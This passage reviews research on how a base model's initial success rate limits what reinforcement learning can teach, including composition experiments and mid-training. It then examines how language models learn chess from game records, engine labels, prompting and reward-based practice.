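Researchers estimate coverage with pass@k. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pre-training, those that started with a higher pass@k generally still had a higher one afterwards. They suggest using pass@k to predict, with little compute, whether reinforcement learning will help. But the relationship between pass@k before and after training doesn't by itself show that coverage determines the gain, because a model that starts ahead could finish ahead even if reinforcement learning added the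 same amount to every model.

### The worst case

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how much a poor starting point can hinder reinforcement learning. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct answer, token for token, and that the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for everything else. In their simplified model, a fixed part turns the text into numerical features, and training adjusts only the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens. They also assume that some setting of this layer would give every correct next token a clearly higher score than the alternatives.

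Under these assumptions, if the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a form of policy gradient can make the model reliable with a number of reward checks roughly proportional to 1/α. A prompt the model gets right one time in a thousand needs about ten times as many checks as one it gets right one time in a hundred. The difficult prompts are those on which the base model does no better than blind guessing. If an answer has 128 tokens and each token has 32 possible values, as in one of the paper's experiments, a blind guess is right about once in 10^193 attempts.

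To reduce a model's overall error to 5%, reinforcement learning has to succeed on all but the 5% of prompts that the base model is least likely to answer correctly. The amount of training needed therefore depends on the base model's chance of answering correctly at that 5% mark, which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile. They prove that in the worst case, no method that learns only from rewards on complete answers can avoid this dependence. Better pre-training doesn't remove the barrier either, because in the worst case, raising the base model above blind guessing at the 5% mark takes about as many worked examples as bringing its error down to about 5% without reinforcement learning.

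Checking each token as the model writes it keeps the search from growing exponentially with the answer's length. With 32 choices at each of 128 positions, a search that keeps every confirmed token needs at most 4,096 checks to find the answer. In a simulation with 32 clusters of prompts, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion on four of them. Rewarding each token improved the model's results on those four clusters, but rewarding complete answers did not.

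This worst case shows what can happen to language models but doesn't predict what will. Most mathematics problems have many acceptable solutions, which makes success far more likely than if only one exact text counted. A real network also changes its internal features during training, so practice on some problems can help with others. The worst case leaves out this kind of help, but the model that trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations also improved on problems with 15 to 20. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue gave most of the reward for correct steps, pass@1 on those longer problems rose by another 4 to 5 points, a useful gain but far smaller than the difference between 4,096 checks and 10^193.

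Single chess moves are far from this worst case. Even if a model chose at random among thirty legal moves, 24% of groups of eight rollouts would include the right one. Training is therefore more likely to stall because the model is confident in a wrong move.

### Knowing two operations without combining them

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes two things a base model may lack: the individual skills a solution needs, and the ability to produce a complete solution at least occasionally. The experiment applies two operations to five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. For example, F turns 58214 into 82145, and G then turns that into 12145. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a checker verifies every intermediate string.

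Qu prepared six copies of each of three small models. Some learned only F, and others learned F and G separately. Some copies of both kinds then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations. Each copy made 64 attempts at 150 held-out problems, then went through the same 150 GRPO updates, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after reinforcement learning. The later figure is an average over three runs.

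| Supervised training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

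Qwen3-1.7B learned to perform F and G perfectly when each was given separately, but it failed all 9,600 attempts at combining them, and reinforcement learning left its success rate at zero. After 100 examples of combinations it succeeded 6.4% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45.2%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%, so reinforcement learning did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. But the final success rate and pass@64 are so close that the model must have solved a little under half the problems almost every time and hardly ever solved the others.

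Gemma also started with no successes on the held-out problems, yet it reached 47.6%. It seems to break the rule only because the test was too small to show its rare successes. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six just once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts on the held-out problems would fail about 64% of the time. Qu reports only the average of Gemma's three runs, which could hide large differences between runs that found a rare success early and runs that didn't.

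The role of individual skills is less clear. Copies of the model that learned only F and then saw 300 combinations still scored close to zero on G alone, yet they used G correctly in some longer solutions. Testing skills separately can therefore miss a skill that the model can use only within a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that measuring individual skills improves on predictions made from complete solutions.

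Knowing the separate operations did make the supervised examples more effective. After supervised training on 300 combinations, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 75.1% of the time if it had already learned both operations, and 0.3% if it had learned only F. In this experiment, reinforcement learning could start only if the model occasionally produced complete solutions, and a model that knew both operations needed fewer supervised examples to reach that point.

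The Llama model that Yuan and colleagues trained on string functions succeeded occasionally from the start, but the two Qwen models each failed all 9,600 of their attempts.

### Reasoning habits

A model can also have habits that make it more likely to succeed on problems it has never solved. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

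The team looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team fine-tuned Llama on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

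Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked just as well. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and changing course, which were useful for Countdown, and weakened the other two.

These habits help because they let a model make several attempts within one answer. Suppose each combination of numbers it tries has a 10% chance of being right. A model that stops after one combination succeeds 10% of the time, but one that checks its results and tries up to ten succeeds 65% of the time. Reinforcement learning then has many more successes to reward. Models can differ in these habits and still have similar initial accuracy, as Qwen and Llama did.

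Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether Llama could learn the habits from more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite them as questions, reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning on Countdown. A control version of Llama, trained on pages rewritten in the same format but without the habits, improved little. This comparison is strong evidence that the habits mattered, but it covered only one game and relied on a larger model's rewriting.

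### What mid-training is for

These results suggest that mid-training can give the base model occasional successes on the tasks that reinforcement learning will use later, in addition to raising the model's own scores. The 100 combination examples in Qu's experiment did this on a tiny scale, as did the 8.3 million tokens of reasoning for Llama.

Mid-training and reinforcement learning share a limited compute budget, however. Zhang, Neubig and Yue estimate that reinforcement learning on one problem, with six rollouts of 2,048 tokens each, takes as much compute as next-token training on about 20,000 tokens. They divided fixed budgets between the two stages, using mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations in both. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. The reverse split gave the best pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

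With more compute, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. Mid-training therefore reduced the compute needed for reliable answers, but the model could learn to solve longer problems without it. Unlike the Qwen models in Qu's experiment, the base model here could already solve some of the training problems, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward.

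Research on larger models mostly supports mid-training. *PRISM* (2026) studied seven open base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and reports that mid-training makes reinforcement learning substantially more effective, and that the choice of data matters more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. In *MidTool* (2026), models mid-trained to use software tools learned faster at first. Models without this mid-training eventually earned similar rewards in training but still did worse on outside tests, so training rewards alone would not have shown this benefit.

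Variety in the mid-training data may help too. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models first trained on their own solutions, written with several problem-solving strategies. After reinforcement learning, their average pass@64 was 48.1%, compared with 44.2% for reinforcement learning alone. On the 2025 AIME, the best version reached 23.3% against 16.9%. One would expect this result if a wider range of starting solutions gives reinforcement learning more to select from.

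A higher final score doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning added more, because the model may have started ahead. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that its mid-trained model started about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. It was still about two points ahead after 20 steps of reinforcement learning, which doesn't show that the advantage grew.

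Mid-training can also make a model worse. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), any amount of supervised mid-training lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base. Adding reinforcement learning to the mid-training stage brought the average to 36.6%, slightly above the original 35.7%. The supervised mid-training may have added little because the model had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

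*Physics of Language Models* (2026) recommends starting even earlier, by including reasoning throughout training so that a model's internal representations develop with it. It cites a model that was pre-trained only on error-free solutions and then failed to learn error correction in post-training. Fine-tuning the whole model fixed such gaps only when it lasted about as long as pre-training. The experiments with Llama, however, suggest that small additions can be enough when the model lacks a habit but already has the arithmetic it needs.

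### Measuring the starting point in real models

The clearest evidence comes from very simple tasks. The models that solved arithmetic problems had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and learned from solutions in a single fixed format. Qu's models needed only two operations. Real problems in mathematics or programming can have several different solutions, and there is often no agreed list of the skills each one needs. Nobody can say exactly how many more operations a large model is handling than it saw in pre-training, because the problems in its pre-training text aren't sorted by number of operations.

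Tests on easy problems in ordinary mathematics agree with the small experiments. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 samples. However, continuing training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to stop raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient grading, so a short run can make reinforcement learning look more limited than it is.

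The account is most useful for hard problems, but it is also most difficult to test on them. Whenever reinforcement learning succeeds on a task where the model's initial success rate appeared to be zero, someone can say that the model must have had a small chance of success all along. This was true for Gemma, but Qu found the evidence only after seeing the result. A fair test would sample the training prompts themselves, set a threshold for "too rare" in advance, and predict which models will improve. Qu proposes such a procedure but has no principled way to choose the threshold, which would depend on how many rollouts the training run can include.

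The starting point also changes during training. As a model becomes reliable on problems with 11 operations, it may begin to solve those with 15, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing new training problems as this happens. So even if the base model fails a problem in every sample, it may still learn to solve it by training on easier ones first. Testing the model on that problem alone would not show this.

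## The view that game records teach chess and chat training hides it

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues whatever text it receives instead of taking turns in a conversation. Within days, people found that it could play chess. Carlini reported that it could beat a casual player, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game without making a few illegal moves.

The discovery suggested that predicting the next move in written games is enough to learn chess. On this view, chat models learned chess from the same kind of text, but their training for conversation hides the skill. A chat model that plays badly would need a better prompt rather than practice.

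### A completion model against chat models

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) tested four OpenAI models in several hundred games, mostly against Stockfish at reduced strength. The two completion models had to continue a game record whose header usually named Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi and gave their ratings. The two chat models were told to play as a grandmaster, then received each move as a separate message. The ratings below count any game with an illegal output as a loss.

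| Model | Input | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal output | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | One text to continue | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 | One text to continue | 52 | 98% | No estimate |
| gpt-4 | Chat messages | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat messages | 30 | 93% | No estimate |

The 16% makes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct look less reliable than it was. In 49 of its 70 illegal outputs, it wrote "1-0", the notation for a White win, and it was playing Black in all but one of those games. Stockfish judged White to be clearly winning in 44 of the 48 positions that Acher checked. Human players usually resign such games, so "1-0" is a likely way for the record to continue. Only 0.3% of the model's roughly 23,000 moves were illegal, or 0.09% if the "1-0" outputs are excluded. The real violations included moving a piece that shielded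 the king from check and jumping over another piece.

Acher's overall estimate was 1750, give or take 50. An OpenAI employee had estimated about 1800. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured 1755 in games on Lichess, mostly against other programs. These ratings come from different pools of opponents, so they are only roughly comparable.

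The model could do more than repeat famous games. When Acher began 73 games with ten random moves, the model played on without an illegal move in 71 of them. Against an opponent that played random moves, it won 44 of the 45 games it completed legally and drew the other.

In November 2026, the gap between the two GPT-3.5 models remained on ChessBenchLLM, a public table of estimated ratings on the Lichess classical scale. The completion model was rated 1643, still the highest of any model that does not reason before moving, and 99.6% of its moves were legal at the first attempt. The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was rated −500, with 47.8% legal. Two other models had exactly the same rating, so −500 is probably the table's minimum. A program that plays random legal moves is rated 400, which suggests that the chat model's rating mostly reflects its illegal moves.

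This is the most striking comparison in favour of the view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chat training. OpenAI has not published the training data of either model, and they may differ in how much chess they were trained on as well as in the format of their input. The older text-davinci-003 also continued plain text, yet it made an illegal move in almost every game, so that format alone isn't enough for legal play. And gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been through instruction tuning, so learning to follow instructions doesn't necessarily destroy the ability to play.

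### What OpenAI put into GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games in PGN format, all between players rated 1800 or higher. This filter removes many of the mistakes a model would otherwise learn to predict, but the stronger players' mistakes remain.

The company's researchers also tested base models of various sizes from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles. They wrote each puzzle as the list of moves leading up to the position and checked whether the model continued with the right move. Larger models solved more puzzles, even without training on them. These models had not been through chat training or reinforcement learning, so any chess skill they had came from learning to predict text.

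The disclosure strengthens the case against chat training. GPT-4 was trained on games by good players, yet in Acher's test the chat version made illegal moves in a third of its games and played several hundred points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A complete lack of chess games in training can't explain those results. But the paper doesn't give the number of games or their share of the training text, and the completion model may have been trained on many more.

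### Finding the board inside a model

A game record doesn't show the board, so a model that plays legal moves late in a new game must somehow keep track of the pieces. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) tested this by training language models on chess notation and giving them short prompts. If the notation writes each move as a starting square followed by a destination, a tester can supply the starting square and check whether the model completes a legal move.

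*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) looked for a representation of the board in the internal activity of two small models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters. Both were trained from scratch to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. Nobody gave them the rules or a picture of the board. The larger model played legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, rated about 1300, which implies a rating of about 1400 by the Elo formula. By the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games it played differed from every game in the training data.

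At each point in the text, every layer of the model produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations. Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square of the board. The probe computes

P = softmax(A · W)

where A is the list of activations and W is a table of 512 × 13 weights. The 13 results are the probabilities that the square is empty or holds one of the twelve kinds of piece. Karvonen fitted the weights on 10,000 games that the model had not trained on, then tested them on another 10,000. The best set of probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares.

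A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it is too simple to work out the position from the moves. If it identifies the pieces correctly, the model must already have done most of that work. The same kind of probe got 74.7% on a network with random weights, presumably because many squares are easy to guess. The evidence of learning is therefore the difference between 74.7% and the trained model's 99.6%, not the 99.6% alone.

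A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Karvonen also edited the activations. In each of 5,000 positions, the program found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's pattern for that piece on that square, leaving the written moves unchanged. If the model chooses its moves from an internal board, it should then play as though the piece were missing. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. The model's choice of move therefore depends on the internal board.

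The internal board can rely on clues that a chess player wouldn't need. Game records mark every check with a plus sign. In a test Prince describes, an eight-layer model trained on about 16 million games had a nearly 40% chance of choosing an illegal move when that sign was removed from positions with a check. The model had learned to use the annotation instead of always working out the check from the pieces.

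Karvonen's result is the best evidence that prediction alone can teach a model the rules of chess and how to track the position. It is weaker evidence about general language models, because chess is a small part of their training text. The moves of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are almost always legal, which suggests that a large model can learn the same thing, but outsiders can't inspect its activations to check.

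### Outplaying the people in the records

As described earlier, *Transcendence* found that a model trained to imitate chess games can, at low temperature, play better than the people who played them. Its 50-million-parameter models were trained only on the moves and results of Lichess games, one using players rated up to 1000 and another using players rated up to 1300. With the temperature close to zero, both played at about 1500 on the Lichess scale.

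Suppose one player always finds the right move in openings and chooses at random among thirty moves in endgames, while another does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings and half are endgames, each player is right 51.7% of the time. A model that perfectly matches their combined games gives the right move a probability of 51.7% in every position, and each wrong move 1.7%. It does no better than either player with ordinary sampling, but always chooses the right move near zero temperature.

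*Transcendence* proves the general result. If every position is equally likely to come from any of the players, the model's average score under ordinary sampling is the average of their scores, so it can't exceed the best player's. Sampling at a low temperature can beat the best player's score if the most common move is good often enough. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. The gain was much larger in a few positions, as one would expect if the lower temperature mainly removed occasional blunders.

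Acher's results for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct fit this explanation. The model's rating was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8, so part of its strength came from always choosing the most likely move.

This way of improving has a limit. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The stronger group's games also varied less in positions common enough to compare. Averaging can't correct a mistake that most of the players share, such as the losing pawn capture.

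### When an engine writes the labels

Some models trained by prediction play like grandmasters, but they learned from more than game records. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates, an average of 29 per position. To choose a move, a program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and plays the one with the highest value, without looking further ahead.

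The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against mostly other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The system also had outside help, since it received the list of legal moves, and Stockfish could choose among its five best moves when they all seemed almost certain to win.

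Since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 1755 in a similar pool, the engine-trained model led by 544 points, which gives an expected score of about 96% under the Elo formula. Besides the labels, the models differed in that the language model had to find legal moves by itself and wasn't built for chess. Still, Stockfish's evaluations contain information that human game records don't. In the running example, training on the evaluations would teach the rook move, using the same kind of loss that teaches the capture from game records.

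Ruoss and colleagues also compared different kinds of engine label. With small models and the same number of training examples, a model trained to evaluate individual moves was about 250 rating points stronger than one trained only to name Stockfish's best move. Even from a record of perfect moves, then, a model would learn less than from numerical scores for the alternatives.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues brought this approach closer to an ordinary language model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network with the architecture of Google's Gemini on game text alone. The text gave a position, then some or all of the legal moves with Stockfish's evaluations, then the best move. The model had to write all of this itself. Its best move was legal in 99.9% of puzzle positions and 99.6% of randomly generated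 ones, and it updated the board after a move almost without error. Virtually none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of its test games had appeared in its training data.

Without search, the model's estimated rating was 2923. When a program used the model to search possible continuations, with 2,000 simulations per move, the estimate rose to 3209. The scale comes from computer opponents playing blitz, and the version with search would be too slow for real blitz games, so neither figure is comparable with a human rating.

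Schultz and colleagues then trained the model on written-out search trees, in which it listed promising moves, the replies and the resulting evaluations before choosing a move. It produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and larger trees made it play better. Next-token prediction can therefore teach a model to search if the text contains searches. Ordinary game records contain only the moves played, not the alternatives the players considered.

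These two projects show that transformers and next-token prediction can produce strong chess. They don't show that human game records can produce it, because both projects relied on analysis by a program far stronger than any human.

### Dynomight's four explanations

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight played a range of language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. As Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes, the results were poor except for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Dynomight offered four possible explanations:

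- Large enough base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess games than the others.
- Some transformer architectures are better suited to chess.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model learns chess well only if games make up a large enough share of its text.

The architecture explanation looks weakest, since several research teams have trained fairly standard transformers to play well. The amount of chess and its share of the text are plausible causes, and OpenAI's filter shows that it paid some attention to chess data. Only the developers could test these explanations properly, by changing the number of games and repeating the training. Some readers suspected that OpenAI had given the completion model special treatment for chess. A concealed engine is unlikely, because an engine wouldn't try to jump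 one piece over another, but extra training on chess remains possible.

Later tests suggest that instruction tuning makes chess ability harder to reach but does not destroy it. Willison (2024) summarises Dynomight's follow-up, which got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The most effective changes were including three examples of positions with legal replies and having the model repeat the whole game before adding its move. Repeating the game puts an unbroken list of moves directly before the new one, as in the game records from pre-training. Fine-tuning gave less convincing results.

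*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post from before the completion model's release, had already reported that ChatGPT, then notorious for illegal moves, could play at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt. In another experiment, fine-tuning the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo on chess worked much better when each game appeared as one block of moves than when the moves alternated between user and assistant messages. Critics replied that the alternating format was unfamiliar and might just need more training examples. A commenter in *Rauno's Shortform* had heard that a little fine-tuning restores a chat model's chess ability, but gave no figures.

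### Telling a hidden ability from a missing one

If a change to the prompt makes a model play better, the model either had the ability already or learned it from the prompt. The amount of information in the prompt helps distinguish these cases. The replies in Dynomight's three examples contained about 15 bits of information about which moves to play, at about five bits per move. That is too little to learn chess from, so the examples must have drawn on something GPT-4o already knew.

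Fine-tuning is harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers used up to 50,000 puzzles at a time, and by the same estimate the answers could contain some 250,000 bits. That is enough to teach a good deal of chess, so improving on similar puzzles wouldn't show that the model already had the skill. A better test is to fine-tune on easy problems and measure the effect on hard ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, training on easy puzzles raised the average score, but the models did no better than before on puzzles rated 2000 or higher.

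Another useful control would be a model of the same size that had read very few games. If it needed 100,000 fine-tuning examples to reach a level that a chat model reached after 100, the difference would have to come from pre-training. If both needed about the same number, the skill would be coming from fine-tuning.

Karvonen found a hidden ability more directly. Stronger players choose different moves, so a model has to estimate how strong the players are to predict their games well. A probe of the larger model's activations could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe of an untrained network. When games began with 20 random moves, the probe classified 99.4% of them as games between weak players. The model's score against Stockfish's lowest level also fell after random openings, from 69.6% in ordinary games to 16.7%.

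Karvonen then averaged the model's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and added the difference to the activations during play. In the games with random openings, the model's score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The adjustment was fixed and contained no information about the positions in those games, so it could hardly have taught the model which moves to play. The model could already play better but was predicting the moves of weak players. In ordinary games, the score rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, so there was little hidden skill left to bring out.

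A chat model may play badly for a similar reason, if a conversation about chess looks less like a serious game than a PGN file does. Acher changed the names and ratings in the header and found no clear effect on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. But both headers described very strong players, so the test doesn't show how a header with weak players would affect the model's play.

If a model fails on every prompt tried, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Dynomight found that merely ending the prompt with a space after the move number made open models play much worse, probably because the space changed how the next move was split into tokens. Failure is stronger evidence that the ability is missing if it persists across many prompt formats, with examples in the prompt, and after some fine-tuning.

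Testing legality and strength separately also helps. If a model plays illegal moves in a chat but legal ones in a game record, it can follow the position and the chat format is hiding that ability. If its moves are legal in every format but still weak, it more likely lacks judgement. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is closer to the second case. It almost always plays legal moves, but it solved only 66.5% of the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, while their engine-trained model solved 95.4%.

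Some of that judgement may still be hidden. One early tester noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could predict the reply that exploited its own blunder, and suggested that a little search would make it stronger. But that reply is easier to see once the blunder is on the board, and the model would still have to look for it before moving. Dynomight's best prompts brought GPT-4o nearly to the completion model's level, which is good evidence of hidden chess ability at roughly that strength, but not of anything stronger.

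## The view that a language model must practise chess to play it well

A good prompt can help a model use the chess it learned from game records, but it can't add what the records leave out. If a model needs what is missing to play well rather than just legally, it will have to practise by choosing moves itself, finding out how good they were, and changing its choices. Several teams have given language models this kind of practice since 2025, with very uneven results.

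### What a game record leaves out

The most obvious omission is the board. Karvonen's small models learned to work out the position from the moves, but they had trained on millions of games and nothing else. General models are much worse at this. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gave two reasoning models the moves of a game as a long conversation and asked them to write out the resulting position. DeepSeek-R1 got 5 of 100 positions right, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking got one.

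A record also shows only the move that somebody played. In a position with 30 legal moves, it gives no direct information about the other 29, and it leaves out the reasons for the choice. In the running example, the record of the rook move is the same whether the player worked out why the pawn capture loses or never noticed the capture.

A bare record of a game also doesn't show which moves were bad. It usually gives the result, but one result covers perhaps forty moves by each player, and a player who makes the mistake of taking the pawn may still win.

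Game records cover positions that people reach, but a model's own mistakes can lead to positions outside those records. If the model makes an odd mistake on 2% of its moves, it has a 55% chance of making at least one in forty moves, and it must play the rest of the game from the resulting position.

Chess books and annotated games fill some of these gaps, but chess material of all kinds is a small part of general text. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* that chess gets minimal coverage in pre-training. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) write in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* that developers rarely emphasise it. Neither team measured how much of the pre-training text is about chess.

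### Grading every move

Hwang and colleagues tested whether rewards could make up for weak chess knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles, sampling eight answers per position. The prompt gave the position in FEN and listed the legal moves, and the model reasoned in words before choosing a move. One version gave a reward of 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The other used each move's chance of winning as the reward, as estimated by the engine-trained network of Ruoss and colleagues.

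The graded reward usually worked better. With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B failed completely. Judging by the GRPO formulas, this may be because a group of eight wrong moves contains no information about chess. Such a group can still produce a large update, because the team also gave rewards of 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.1 for writing in English. If all eight moves are wrong and one answer is badly formatted, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. The update is then as large as when one answer in eight has the right move. A model that rarely solves a puzzle could therefore spend much of its training on formatting.

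Even with graded rewards, every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the 10,000 test puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right, so a model that found each move half the time would solve a quarter of the two-move puzzles. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of the same puzzles by continuing game records. It is probably a much larger model and may have been trained on far more chess text, so this isn't a fair comparison of text training and practice, but it does show that practice on a few thousand graded positions wasn't enough to match what that model had learned from text.

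The 25% to 30% may even overstate the models' chess ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VAM* that standard chess notation, which Hwang's team used for the list of legal moves, marks a check with a plus sign and a checkmate with a hash sign. A model can therefore find a checkmate by looking for the hash. In one published sample, the 3B model chooses the move with the hash even though its reasoning calls the move risky and wrongly places the black king in the centre instead of the corner. Scores fell substantially when Hwang and colleagues switched to UCI notation, which gives only the starting and destination squares. They suspect that the models had seen less UCI in pre-training, but the loss of the marks could explain the drop equally well.

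How the grader scores the second-best move also matters. Suppose the rook move draws, every other move loses, and the engine ranks the pawn capture second of thirty. A reward based on rank would give the capture about 0.97, almost as much as the rook move. A reward based on the chance of winning would give both moves almost nothing. Only a reward based on expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, would clearly separate them. Zhang and colleagues compared these three rewards on puzzles and found that expected score worked best.

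Rewards based on rank worked less well for Liu and colleagues. Before reinforcement learning, their model chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 23.4% of the time. Training with a rank-based reward lowered this to 12.7%, while rewarding legal moves and top-three moves raised it to 40.2%. Hwang's team, however, found that rewards based on ranks and on winning chances led to similar results, so the best reward probably depends on the starting model as well as the position.

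### Why the rules have to come first

Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to what the models didn't know before practice began. They gave six models, including instruction-tuned versions, a position and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position in FEN. No model gave a correct answer. When asked to pick the better of two moves, the best model was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models learned nothing useful from reinforcement learning when the prompt didn't list the legal moves.

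Better examples of reasoning didn't help. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned two models on about 1,000 analyses by OpenAI's o3. The models then wrote more thorough analyses but reached the same plateau, and Llama did worse than before.

In one published sample, White's queen can take an undefended rook. Qwen2.5-7B, after training with graded rewards, writes about White's "two queens" and a rook, although White has one queen and no rook. It then moves the queen to a square where a pawn can capture it. More reasoning that misdescribes the board in this way is unlikely to help.

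Still, the evidence for the diagnosis is indirect. One wrong character in the FEN counts as a failure, so a model that scores zero may still have some knowledge. The reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps. A direct test would be to teach the same models chess first and then repeat the reinforcement learning, and two other projects come close to that.

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on text that discusses chess rules and tactics. They then fine-tuned it on moves and reasoning from games between language models, after filtering out poor moves. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, giving a reward of 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves. When they skipped the text about rules and tactics, the model couldn't produce the valid answers needed for reinforcement learning.

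| Measure | Qwen3-8B | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, with legal moves listed | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Top-three moves, with legal moves listed | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Legal moves, without the list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| Top-three moves, without the list | 2.1% | 13.3% | 20.2% |

The ratings use ChessArena's own scale, on which a program that plays random legal moves is rated 1524. Qwen3-8B therefore started below random play and finished well above it. The final rating is based on only 16 games, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the rating after SFT. The top-three figures, from 1,000 positions, are better evidence that reinforcement learning helped. But the model remained far weaker than Maia-1100, which imitates players rated about 1100. Maia-1100 chose a top-three move 78.3% of the time and solved 74.6% of puzzles, while the trained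 model solved 10.5%.

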